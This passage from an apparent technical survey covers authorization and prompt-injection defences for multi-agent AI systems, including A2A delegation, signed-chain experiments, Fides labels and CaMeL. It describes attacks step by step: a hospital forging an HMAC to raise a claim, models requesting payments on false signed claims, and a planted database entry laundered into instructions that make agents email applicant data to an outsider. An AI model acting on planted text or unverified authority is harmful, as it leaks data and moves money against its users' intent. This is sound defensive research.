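The weakness that matters most for delegation comes from step 2, where each agent learns only who contacted it directly. Suppose a user delegates to agent A, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, and an attacker controls B. When C needs a credential, its request travels back through B and A, and the user sees what looks like a request from A. The protocol gives the user no way to find out who really asked. If the credential then passes down the chain, B can keep a copy and reuse it. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the originator and every later delegation, along with credentials that only the intended holder can use. They reported the problem to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on the specification.

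### Authority for an agent and authority for a task

AGNTCY's existing software controls what an agent may do in general. Administrators list the tools each agent may call and mark some as needing approval. The software checks the list at every call, so a change takes effect at once. AGNTCY calls this kind of permission standing authority and contrasts it with task-bound authority, which would cover one action on one resource and end with the task. A specialist with standing authority to restart services could restart one at any time, for any reason. With task-bound authority, it could restart the payments service for this engineer's task and do nothing else.

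The tool server can enforce either kind because every request to it names a tool, but an A2A message doesn't name an operation, so the specialist has no stated operation to check when the orchestrator contacts it. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the orchestrator declares the operation it wants, such as "restart the payments service". This resembles the system call that let Tymshare's compiler state whose authority it was using. Because a caller could declare authority it doesn't have, the proposal says a declaration may only narrow what the caller could already do. The specialist must also compare the declaration with the work it infers from the message, and refuse if they don't match.

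Turning a permission into a credential can drop some of its conditions, even if the credential is bound to a task. The engineer asked for a fix "if that's safe", and a task-bound credential would leave out that condition. AGNTCY acknowledges that no server can check a call against an objective written in ordinary prose.

### The NTNU reimbursement experiment

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a test of what the final recipient in a chain of agents can verify. Their example is a medical reimbursement with invented data. After a reimbursement client starts the process, the patient's agent writes an authorization stating the treatment, insurance coverage, beneficiary and maximum amount. The hospital's agent validates the claim and sends it to the insurer's agent, which decides on it. The insurer can authenticate the hospital as the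 sender, but it also needs to know what the patient authorized.

The researchers added protections in three layers.

| Layer | What it adds | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: the ordinary A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed statement by the current sender about itself and the case | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorization, with the chain of delegation, an expiry time and a single-use number | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
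| C3 | A signature on each request, covering its text, sender, receiver and a second single-use number | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The two single-use numbers let the recipient detect different kinds of reuse. If an attacker resends an old request, the recipient recognizes the request's number. If a dishonest sender signs a new request but attaches an already used authorization, the recipient recognizes the authorization's number, even though the request's number is new.

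Donno and colleagues tried fifteen attacks, including impersonating a sender, changing the amount or beneficiary, inserting an extra agent into the chain and replaying old messages. The system rejected fourteen. In the fifteenth, they added permission to approve reimbursements to what the patient's agent had delegated to the hospital. The check on the delegation path accepted it, because it looked only at which agents were in the chain and in what order. A chain with the right agents in it does not guarantee that

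scope of the next agent ⊆ scope of the previous agent

where ⊆ means "contains nothing beyond". The researchers ran this test on the path check alone, so an outsider without the system's keys could not have used the same trick against the whole system.

In a separate experiment, the attacker was the hospital. Layer C2 protects its evidence with an HMAC, a checksum that depends on a secret key. A recipient verifies an HMAC by recomputing it with the same key, so anyone who can check the evidence can also forge it. The hospital, which held the key, raised the limit in an authorization from 120 euros to 9,000 and recomputed the checksum. It then added its own genuine entry to the delegation chain and signed a new request with its genuine signing key. The request passed every check, including the insurer's.

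The HMAC had worked as designed, but it proved only that some holder of the shared key had produced the evidence. It couldn't show which holder, or whether the terms were still the patient's. If the patient's agent had signed the authorization with its own private key, the hospital could have checked the signature but couldn't have produced a valid one for a 9,000-euro authorization.

(The experiment ran on one computer with a fixed chain of four parties. The researchers repeated five of the attacks 100 times each and rejected all 500, but they describe the repetitions as a check that the software behaves consistently. They do not offer them as an estimate of how many attacks it would catch in general.)

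### Credentials that can only shrink

Donno and colleagues also suggest credentials that an intermediary can restrict but not expand, and give Macaroons, a design from 2014, as an example. Macaroons use HMACs too, but without giving everyone the same key. In the reimbursement case, the insurer would keep a secret key K and issue the patient's agent a token t₀. Each later holder could add a restriction by using the token it received as the key for the next one:

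t₀ = HMAC(K, "claim for this patient")
t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "at most 120 euros")
t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "physiotherapy only")

The patient's agent computes t₁ and passes it to the hospital with the text of the restriction, but keeps t₀. The hospital can add the physiotherapy restriction, but it can't replace 120 with 9,000, because that would require t₀, which it can't work out from t₁. The insurer recomputes the chain from K and requires every restriction to hold, so adding a restriction can never enlarge the permission. In Lineage, another design that Donno and colleagues mention, the server that controls the resource manages the delegation chain and enforces the same condition.

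Either design would have stopped the change to 9,000 euros, but the hospital could still claim 120 euros for physiotherapy that the patient never had.

### Authority across a whole workflow

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that agents would still exceed their authority even if nobody could ever trick them with planted text. The paper is a preprint by a single author, at the company Kamiwaza AI, and it sets out requirements for a solution without proposing one. It divides the problem into three:

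- **Transitive delegation** is the question of how much authority each agent in a chain should have. If every agent inherits all the authority of the person who started the work, most of them have more than they need. If each has only its own, they may be unable to finish.
- **Aggregation inference** is the question of whether someone who may see each of several pieces of information may also see what an agent puts together from them.
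- **Temporal validity** concerns permissions that change while the work is going on.

Credentials whose permissions shrink solve much of the first problem. Tallam reports that the tokens in *AIP* withstood all 600 attacks in its tests and took 0.049 milliseconds to verify. Such credentials do not address the second problem, because each access can be within its limits even when the combination is not.

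A system has to choose when to check permission. If it checks only at the start, an agent may go on reading a file that has since become restricted. Checking at each access prevents that but can leave a job half done. A check just before delivery keeps the result from reaching the wrong person, though by then the agents may have done a lot of work for nothing.

Expiry times help less with agents than with people, because agents work fast. Suppose a credential lasts for T seconds, the agent performs v operations a second, and someone withdraws permission just after the credential is issued. If nothing checks for the withdrawal, the agent can perform up to v × T unauthorized operations. At ten operations a second and a five-minute expiry, that is 3,000 operations. Tallam cites a proposal by Parakhin to limit the number of operations instead, so that working faster doesn't let an agent perform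 more unauthorized operations.

One of Tallam's examples shows how a workflow can go wrong without any unauthorized access. An analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The retrieval agent is allowed to read the main documents but not a restricted memo about a contingent liability, so it reads only the main documents. A second agent then writes the summary. If it presents the summary as complete, the analyst may rely on a valuation that doesn't account for the memo, even when every message carries a valid signature.

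Tallam also describes three failures in a working business platform, none involving an attacker. In one, the software failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace and silently fell back on a global permission. In another, it reported that it had tied a session to a workspace when it hadn't. The engineers fixed both by making the request fail. Tallam accepts that three cases from one system don't prove the general theory, but they show that authority can grow by accident.

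### Genuine signatures on false claims

The reimbursement experiments test whether a recipient can trust the record of who authorized what. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the record is valid but the claim is false. They distinguish delivering a message, having the right to sign for an action, and being able to make a tool carry it out. For example, an agent with no right to approve expenses might deliver a message saying that somebody has approved a 100-dollar expense.

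The experiments use paired tasks. In both versions the model reads the same claim, such as "the expense is approved", but the company's records support it in only one. The model can't see the records, so it can't tell the versions apart. The experiments therefore measure how far a cue makes models act on a claim, not how well models detect lies.

One experiment used 60 pairs of tasks to compare five cues about where a claim came from. The table gives the percentage of false claims on which each model requested the protected action, such as paying an expense.

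| Cue accompanying the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsigned) | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Wording that asserts authority | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Verified identity of the source | 0 | 0 | 98.3 |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope provenance | 0 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Metadata that confers no authority | 0 | 83.3 | 95.0 |

No model used provenance in the way a source rule would require. Verified identity made no difference to Llama and stopped Nemotron from acting on any claim, true or false. Nemotron acted most often on metadata that the researchers had intended as a neutral control. Claude never acted in this experiment, so its results can't show whether the cues affected it. An earlier experiment with 24 tasks used a cue that combined a verified identity with delegated authority. This cue made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely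 to act on false claims and raised their rate on true claims by a similar amount, so they complied more often without becoming more accurate.

Results from Zhu and colleagues favour checking proofs of authorization in a gate outside the model. They gave four models false claims with invalid proofs. Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The gate carried out none of the requests because the researchers had programmed it to reject invalid proofs. With such a gate, a model's poor judgment about signatures need not lead to a payment. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the real records, and it chose a safe next step every time.

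The gate accepts a proof if the signatures refer to this particular action and object, the proof is recent, and the signers include a group that the policy accepts. From the last condition Zhu and colleagues derive the "authority cut", the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a valid proof of a false claim:

κ(x) = the size of the smallest group that can authorize action x

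If one manager can approve an expense, the cut is 1. If any two of three managers must sign, it is 2. If the company then lets the finance director approve expenses alone, the cut falls back to 1, however many signatures everyone else needs.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with Llama on 80 tasks. The gate carried out no actions based on false claims when fewer signers than the cut were compromised, but carried out all of them when the number compromised equalled the cut. Under a one-signer policy, one compromised signer was enough, because the signature was genuine and the gate had no access to the records. Claude and Nemotron did not take part because they failed a preliminary test that required certain behaviour as well as correctly formatted answers. The researchers acknowledge that this test may have excluded cautious models.

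The authority cut assumes that signers control their keys independently and that honest signers never sign unsupported false claims. Language models may struggle to meet the second assumption. If the company requires two of three agents to sign any change to a supplier's bank account, and all three rely on the same forged email, the attacker can obtain two genuine signatures without stealing a key. Requiring more signatures can also stop legitimate work. In another of the experiments, Claude requested the action for only 0.8% of true claims under a two-of-three policy.

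### What verified origin settles

Verified origin helps settle who is accountable. If the hospital signs a request for 9,000 euros, it can't easily deny having sent it. But a signature only identifies a key, and someone still has to establish which organization is responsible for what that key signs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that A2A leaves the legal relationship between organizations outside the protocol.

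Whether a message can grant authority also depends on its origin, so a gate can accept a request from the finance director and refuse an identical one from the supplier.

A signature proves who wrote a message, but not whether the message is true or what the recipient may do because of it. Hu, Guo and colleagues point out in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) that an authenticated message can still contain a prompt injection. Signatures also don't prevent boundary laundering. If the mail-reading agent signs a note that repeats the supplier's request, the signature proves only that the agent wrote the note.

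The strongest source rule the company could adopt would require a more specific signature, but much of its strength would come from saying what the recipient may do. The finance director would sign "pay 8,200 euros to the account on file for this invoice", and the payments agent would not act on anything vaguer. This would work, but the signed statement would specify the action, the amount and the payee. It would therefore cover the first three inputs of U(source, use, argument, conditions) and part of the fourth.

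Use rules also depend on verified origin, because without it anyone could pose as the employee who must approve a transfer. Hu and colleagues likewise note that the controls inside an agent need to know where a message came from, but that this information may not survive once the message enters the agent's context or memory. For example, the payments agent might verify the director's signature when her message arrives. An hour later, her message and the supplier's email are both text in the same context, and the gate can no longer apply different rules to them unless the system has kept track of which is which.

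## Fides: labels on data and a check at each tool call

Fides is a design for an agent that tracks which text came from the director and which from the supplier. It labels every piece of data the agent receives and checks the labels before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft described the design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) and tested it on simulated office work.

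Fides is designed to defend against an attacker who can tamper with the emails, files and web pages that an agent's tools fetch, and who can see the effects of some tool calls. Its design assumes that the user, the language model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not defend against malicious tool descriptions.

### Joining two labels

Fides combines labels by Denning's join rule, which Costa and colleagues write as ⊔. The confidentiality half of a label can be simply public or secret, or it can be the set of people who may read the data. If an agent reads a budget labelled (trusted, {Ana, Ben, Chloe}) and a supplier's email labelled (untrusted, {Ben, Chloe, Dev}), anything it then writes gets the label

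(trusted ⊔ untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev}) = (untrusted, {Ben, Chloe})

The integrity half of a label can also be the set of everyone who might have written the data. The join of two labels is then the union of these sets, because anyone who could have altered either document could have influenced the result.

A tool can label each field of its result separately. For example, a mail server can often authenticate the sender's address, so an email tool might label the address trusted and the subject and body untrusted.

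### Hiding data in variables

Agents like these work in a loop. The planner, which decides what to do next, sends the conversation so far to a language model. The model proposes a tool call, the loop runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. In the simplest version with labels, the conversation has a single label, the join of the labels of everything in it. The first untrusted email then makes the whole conversation untrusted, much as under MITRE's low-water mark policy.

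Fides avoids this by keeping the email out of the conversation:

1. The model asks for a tool call, such as reading the three latest emails.
2. The tool returns the emails with their labels.
3. Fides compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation. If adding a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, Fides stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
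4. The model can use that name as an argument in its next tool call.
5. Fides replaces the name with the stored text, which keeps its own label, and a gate checks the call before it goes ahead.

If the user asks the agent to send the three emails to a colleague on Slack, the model proposes a call like send_message(to = colleague, message = #read_emails_0). The model hasn't read the emails, so an instruction planted in one of them couldn't have affected its choice.

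When the model does need to see the contents of a variable, it can call a tool named "inspect". The text then enters the conversation and lowers its integrity to untrusted, which rules out many later actions. (CaMeL, another design from 2025, doesn't give the planner this option.)

### Limited answers from a quarantined model

A model has to read an email to summarize it. Fides gives this job to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model puts its summary in a new variable, which is still untrusted, and the planner can send the summary on without reading it. An attacker can still spoil the summary, for instance by telling the model to leave it blank, but can't use it to make the planner call a different tool.

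Some tasks also require the planner to learn something from the text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check the latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planner can restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. Software then blocks the model from producing any word that doesn't fit the form, a technique called constrained decoding. The task takes five steps:

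1. Read the emails into a variable.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, allowing only yes or no.
3. Inspect that answer.
4. If it is yes, have the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. Call the calendar tool with that variable.

Fides adds the form of an answer to its label. The forms are in order of how much information they can carry:

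yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

where ⊑ means "no more restricted than". The answer in step 3 gets the label ((untrusted, public), yes/no), and a policy can accept it as a basis for action while refusing free text from the same email. This amounts to an endorsement that the company agrees in advance. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

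However, even a small answer can do a lot of damage. If the planner asks whether an email contains a genuine invoice, a false yes is only one bit, but it could be worth 8,200 euros to the attacker. Limiting the form of an answer limits the actions an attacker can bring about but doesn't rule them all out, so the company must still decide whether it would be safe for an attacker to choose each possible answer.

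### Two policies

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the gate.

The first covers consequential actions. The gate permits such a call only if the agent chose it in a trusted context and all its arguments are trusted:

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument n) = trusted

where ℓ gives the integrity label.

The second covers confidentiality. The gate permits a call that sends data to a group of recipients R only if everyone in R belongs to S, the set of people who may read the data:

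R ⊆ S

The second policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. A planted instruction could still make the agent send an email, but only to people already allowed to read its contents. The first policy alone lets the agent reveal restricted data, but only if it decided to do so before any untrusted text could influence it. Security researchers call this robust declassification.

A company can also set different requirements for different parts of a call. For a tool that sends messages, it could use these:

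| Part of the call | What the policy requires | Could the supplier's email supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The choice to send a message | Trusted | No |
| The recipient | Trusted | No |
| The text of the message | Any integrity, if the recipient may read it | Yes |

The email has the same label in all three rows. The label records where the text came from. The policy has different rules for different uses of that text, so the same untrusted text may fill the body of a message but may not determine who receives it. In the notation U(source, use, argument, conditions), the source comes from the label and the use from the text's position in the call.

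In their tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser version of the first policy, which checked only whether the agent had chosen the call in a trusted context and ignored the labels on the arguments. This version applied to bank transfers. Suppose the payments agent used it and its user asked it to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The quarantined model would extract the account number from the email into a variable, and the planner would request the transfer without having read the email. The policy would allow the transfer, and the money would go to whatever account the email named.

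Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a similar attack that takes two days. On Monday an agent stores invoice details that include an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user tells it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Their system keeps the label on the stored invoice and requires trusted arguments for sensitive actions.

Fides formally guarantees explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying secret data to the wrong place but doesn't cover what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, an agent might book a public meeting room only when a confidential email mentions a merger. Anyone who can see the bookings could then learn about the merger through Denning's implicit flow, even though no words from the email appear there. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, which would prevent such flows, but rejected it as too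 restrictive. Noninterference would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret, like the clinic that forbids letters once anyone has opened a patient's record.

### The 2025 tests

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks set in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. To test security, they paired each task with attacks that plant instructions in the data. The attacks were written by someone who knows which tools the agent has. They ran the tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, and averaged the results over five runs.

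AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The test therefore measured how well the gate works when the labels already match the attacks. A real company wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use, so the test can't show how well its staff would label their own data.

In the security tests, which used GPT-4o, an unprotected agent fell for 152 attacks. A competing defence, which picks the tools needed for a task at the start and blocks the rest, let 20 through. Fides let 21 through with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. (AgentDojo's own scoring gave three successes against the full version, which the researchers rejected after inspecting them. The benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful when the gate has blocked the harmful call.)

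The simple labelled agent, which has no variables or quarantined model, also stopped every attack once it had the policy checks. The variables changed how many tasks the agent could still complete when nobody was attacking it, and the table gives these completion rates as percentages.

| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unprotected | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
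| GPT-4o, simple agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, Fides with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, unprotected | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, simple agent with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, Fides with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Fides with o1 completed an average of 61% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 44% for the simple agent with checks and 84% for the unprotected one. Travel was an exception to this pattern. Its policies let agents use many of the tools in an untrusted context as long as they revealed nothing confidential, so the checks rarely blocked the simple agent. GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

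Fides prevents agents from completing some tasks by design. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data contains, as with forwarding three emails. Following the payment instructions in a file is data-dependent, because the agent has to read the file before it knows what to do, and after reading it the agent is no longer allowed to make a transfer. Data-dependent tasks make up about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but no more than 10% in the other two environments. The researchers regard most failures on these tasks as the policy working as intended.

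The tested version didn't include constrained answers, which could allow some failed tasks to succeed when the decision comes down to a yes or no. They wouldn't help with a file of open-ended instructions, since a list of permitted answers can't cover every instruction the file might contain.

A few tasks succeeded even though the researchers had expected them to fail. In one, the user asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was hidden in a variable, but the amount was visible because it was a trusted field. GPT-4o treated the amount as suspicious and changed the password without looking at the description.

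### Label creep

Labels tend to become more restrictive as an agent works, until nearly everything is untrusted or secret. This is called label creep. One untrusted email is enough to use up the agent's integrity. Confidentiality usually runs out more gradually. After the agent has read n documents, the people who may see what it writes are

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

and each new document can remove readers but never add one. An agent that answers a morning's mail in a single conversation could end up allowed to write to nobody except its own user.

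Variables delay this, because data that stays in a variable doesn't change the conversation's label. In the 2025 tests, variables did so only for integrity. Once the agent has to open a variable, someone can either endorse the data inside or approve the later actions one at a time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, compares the two using an email that lists ten jobs, each requiring a protected action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again, but if the agent opens it without endorsement, the user has to approve each call separately.

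Endorsing the whole email at once is convenient but risky, because a user who skims the first few jobs and endorses the list has also authorized the ninth. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers may try to manipulate what the user sees when asked to endorse, and they leave the design of a safe prompt to future work. They chose not to offer a similar one-time decision to declassify confidential data. They prefer to ask the user about each disclosure, because whether someone should reveal private information depends so much on the situation.

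The agent Prudentia builds on Fides by telling the model about the labels and policies, so the model can plan around them. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to. If it only needs to show the contents to the user, it can skip the request for endorsement.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier evaluations made labels look worse than they are. Those evaluations gave the protected agent no human help, and compared it with an unprotected agent that acted freely. Agents in real products usually ask for permission before a consequential action. So the researchers counted how many approvals each agent would need if people approved every reasonable request. These are their results on AgentDojo with GPT-5:

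| Agent | Tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential call | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| The same agent with labels and checks | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| Fides | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

On this measure Fides does better than an ordinary agent, and a stronger model with more information about the rules does better still. The advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Fides completed 50.3% of tasks without approvals and Prudentia 42.5%. The extra planning also raises the cost. An average banking task with GPT-4o cost about 0.4 cents with labels and checks alone, 1.5 cents with Fides and 3.9 cents with Prudentia, though the researchers hadn't tried to reduce these costs.

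*APPA* (2026) tries to contain untrusted text by opening a separate branch of the conversation when the agent needs one, which keeps what the branch reads out of the main conversation. It doesn't undo anything the branch has already done to the outside world. Another approach estimates which inputs influenced the model's answer and drops the labels of the others. This is more permissive but depends on the estimate being right.

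### Checking each argument

A gate can also reduce the effect of label creep by checking where each argument came from, even if the agent has read untrusted text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares this approach with the Fides policies on AgentDojo. The comparison used the benchmark's standard GPT-4o agent, without Fides's variables and quarantined model, so it tests the policies but not the full Fides design. The researchers ran every version with and without a simple extra defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

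With the reminder, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks with no gate, 33.2% under the Fides policies and 62.5% under the rules for individual arguments. Attacks took effect in 0.3% of runs under the Fides policies and 0.2% under the argument rules. Under the argument rules, an agent that has read an untrusted web page can still send a message, as long as the user asked for one and the address came from the user or another trusted source.

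Enforcing these rules takes more than a record of where data came from. Suppose the user says "delete the largest file". The agent gets that file's name from a directory listing, but the names of files it might delete by mistake or because of an attack come from the same listing. The gate therefore determines independently which listed file is the largest and blocks the deletion of any other.

Someone has to write such a rule for each kind of choice, and can miss one. In one of the benchmark's travel tasks, the user wanted a highly rated hotel under a certain price, while the attacker wrote text asking for the most expensive hotel in Paris on the same dates. The attacker's hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the user had asked for a booking, but the gate had no rule about prices or ratings. It let the attacker's booking through in three of the runs without the reminder.

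Requiring trusted arguments for every sensitive action would have prevented the transfer to the false account, but it would also have blocked a lot of useful work. When Girrens and Wang switched on label checks in their system, its completion rate on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected plans that passed untrusted results to sensitive tools. Many legitimate jobs involve passing such results, such as paying a new supplier with an account number that came from outside the company.

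### Microsoft's use of Fides in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft released a version of Fides in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as an experimental feature that developers must turn on. Once they do, it puts untrusted tool results into variables by default and sends them to a quarantined model when the agent needs to process them.

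The experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI is narrower. According to Microsoft, it applies policies to selected tools from GitHub's own server and doesn't yet support other servers. If a developer asks for labels, the GitHub server marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The trusted label can be wrong, since an employee can paste an outsider's text into a private repository.

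Microsoft has proposed a wider system of labels for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that many agents use to call tools. MCP servers would send labels with their results and publish policies for their tools. Microsoft has released prototypes, including a gateway that adds labels to the results of existing servers, and plans to seek agreement from the MCP community.

One example policy covers posting to a Teams channel. The gate allows the message if the agent's context was trusted when it decided to send it. Otherwise, the gate looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them may read its contents. If some may not, the gate asks the user whether to send it and identifies the people who would see the information for the first time.

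Microsoft lists several limitations of the Agent Framework version. An untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it. An approval request covers only the blocked call and doesn't show the user all the labels behind it. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public.

That last default could be dangerous when agents hand work to each other. If the payments agent got the mail-reading agent's notes through an unlabelled tool, the supplier's words would reach it marked as trusted, which is boundary laundering. In tests that used Fides as a baseline, *MAS-Guard* (2026) kept untrusted output from other agents behind references, as Fides does with emails, and let the planner see only yes-or-no answers and choices from a list.

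## Multi-CaMeL: separate channels for instructions and data

MAS-Guard protects an agent that reads other agents' answers. Untrusted text can also travel the other way, when one agent writes it into the instructions it gives another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and coined the term "boundary laundering". They built a system of three agents, each protected by a defence called CaMeL, but a planted database entry still made the system email job applicants' details to an outsider.

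### How CaMeL works

CaMeL grew out of a design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* to keep planted text away from tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, and the planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, handles the results only by name. Fides uses the same arrangement.

The dual-model design protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits Google DeepMind researchers with pointing out this flaw. Like the looser Fides policy, the design would let the false account number through.

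The Google DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to close this gap:

1. The privileged model, or planner, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. From these alone it writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
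3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks this record against a policy.

If an employee told the payments agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice, the planner might write:

```
email   = get_latest_email(supplier)
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("find the amount and account", email)
transfer(amount = invoice.amount, payee = invoice.account)
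```

The planner finishes the program before anything opens the email, so the email can't add a fourth line. The account number is untrusted because it comes from an untrusted email. Under a policy that accepts only trusted payees, the interpreter would refuse the transfer or ask the employee to approve it.

Willison notes that a company could rent a powerful planner from a cloud provider and run a small quarantined model on its own machines, because the planner never reads the company's data. He is less happy that CaMeL's users have to write and maintain the policies.

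Each CaMeL policy is a short Python function that examines one tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from the user. Such a function can't naturally express a requirement about the whole task, such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket you open". A run-time monitor couldn't enforce that requirement either, for the reason Schneider gave about a hospital that must eventually delete a record. But CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, so CaMeLoT can examine it before it runs. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner and prompts it for a better program.

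Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on seven unsafe plans for responding to security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL's policies can't express. One rule is meant to ensure that a person approves before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. As written, it checks only that the plan has requested approval, so it relies on the request tool to halt the plan if the person refuses.

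### How a database entry became an instruction

In the system that Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked, an orchestrator takes the user's request and calls two other agents as if they were tools. One can query a database, and the other can send Slack messages and emails. Each agent has its own planner, quarantined model and interpreter, and GPT-5.2 serves as both the planner and the quarantined model. In the attack, the user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack. An attacker has planted an entry in the applicant database with instructions to email the information to an outside address as well.

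1. The orchestrator's planner writes a program that gets the records from the database agent, has the quarantined model summarize them, and asks the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent's planner writes a program with a single query. The query returns the records, including the planted entry, but the planner never reads them.
3. The orchestrator's interpreter stores the records in a variable. Its quarantined model summarizes them, and the planted request survives in the summary.
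4. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into a sentence that asks the notification agent to send it to Julie. This sentence becomes the notification agent's instructions.
5. The notification agent's planner reads the whole sentence, planted request included, as its user's request. It writes a program that sends a Slack message to Julie and an email to the outsider.

The orchestrator and the database agent run the same programs whether or not the planted entry is there. Only the notification agent's program changes, and its planner is supposed to read the instructions it receives. The planted text was data until step 4, when the orchestrator's program put it into a sentence addressed to a planner.

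In his 2023 article, Willison pointed out that the dual-model design fails if someone tricks the user into pasting untrusted text into a request. In a hierarchy of agents, the parent agent is the child's user, and it routinely pastes text into requests. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes a related attack that turns sub-agents into confused deputies and redirects the sequence of calls between agents. The attack works because multi-agent systems rely on sub-agents' reports on a task's progress.

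Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off CaMeL's data policies for this test, but a policy in the notification agent might not have helped. The agent's planner copied the outside address from its instructions into its program, so the interpreter would treat the address as coming from the user. A policy that accepts any address the user supplies would let the email through. A list of approved addresses would stop it, and so could a check in the orchestrator's interpreter, which still had the summary marked as untrusted when it sent the instruction.

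CaMeL stops attacks that must hijack one particular agent. In an attack from *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), planted text in public data makes a database agent query a private database. When Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to every agent in that system, the attack failed in all five trials because the database agent's planner never read the public data.

### Why individually secure agents can form an insecure system

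Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools a system calls and in what order, given the results of earlier calls. An agent or multi-agent system has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches. For example, "If the invoice is over 10,000 euros, ask the director; otherwise pay it" is a single plan, even though the invoice determines which branch runs.

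Their claim covers systems in which the agents form a tree. The user talks to the agent at the top, and every other agent has exactly one parent and treats that parent's messages as user messages. They claim that any such system lacks control-flow integrity if it has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, even if every agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

The proof depends on what the researchers call an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

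- For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any two tools X and Y that an agent has, and any input q, some instruction makes the agent call X(q) and then call Y with an input that depends on the result. X and Y can be the same tool, and either can be another agent.

Suppose an agent B has a tool T that returns untrusted data. Since the system has at least two agents, B has a child or a parent.

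- If B has a child C, the second part of the assumption provides an instruction that makes B call T and then give C an instruction that depends on the result.
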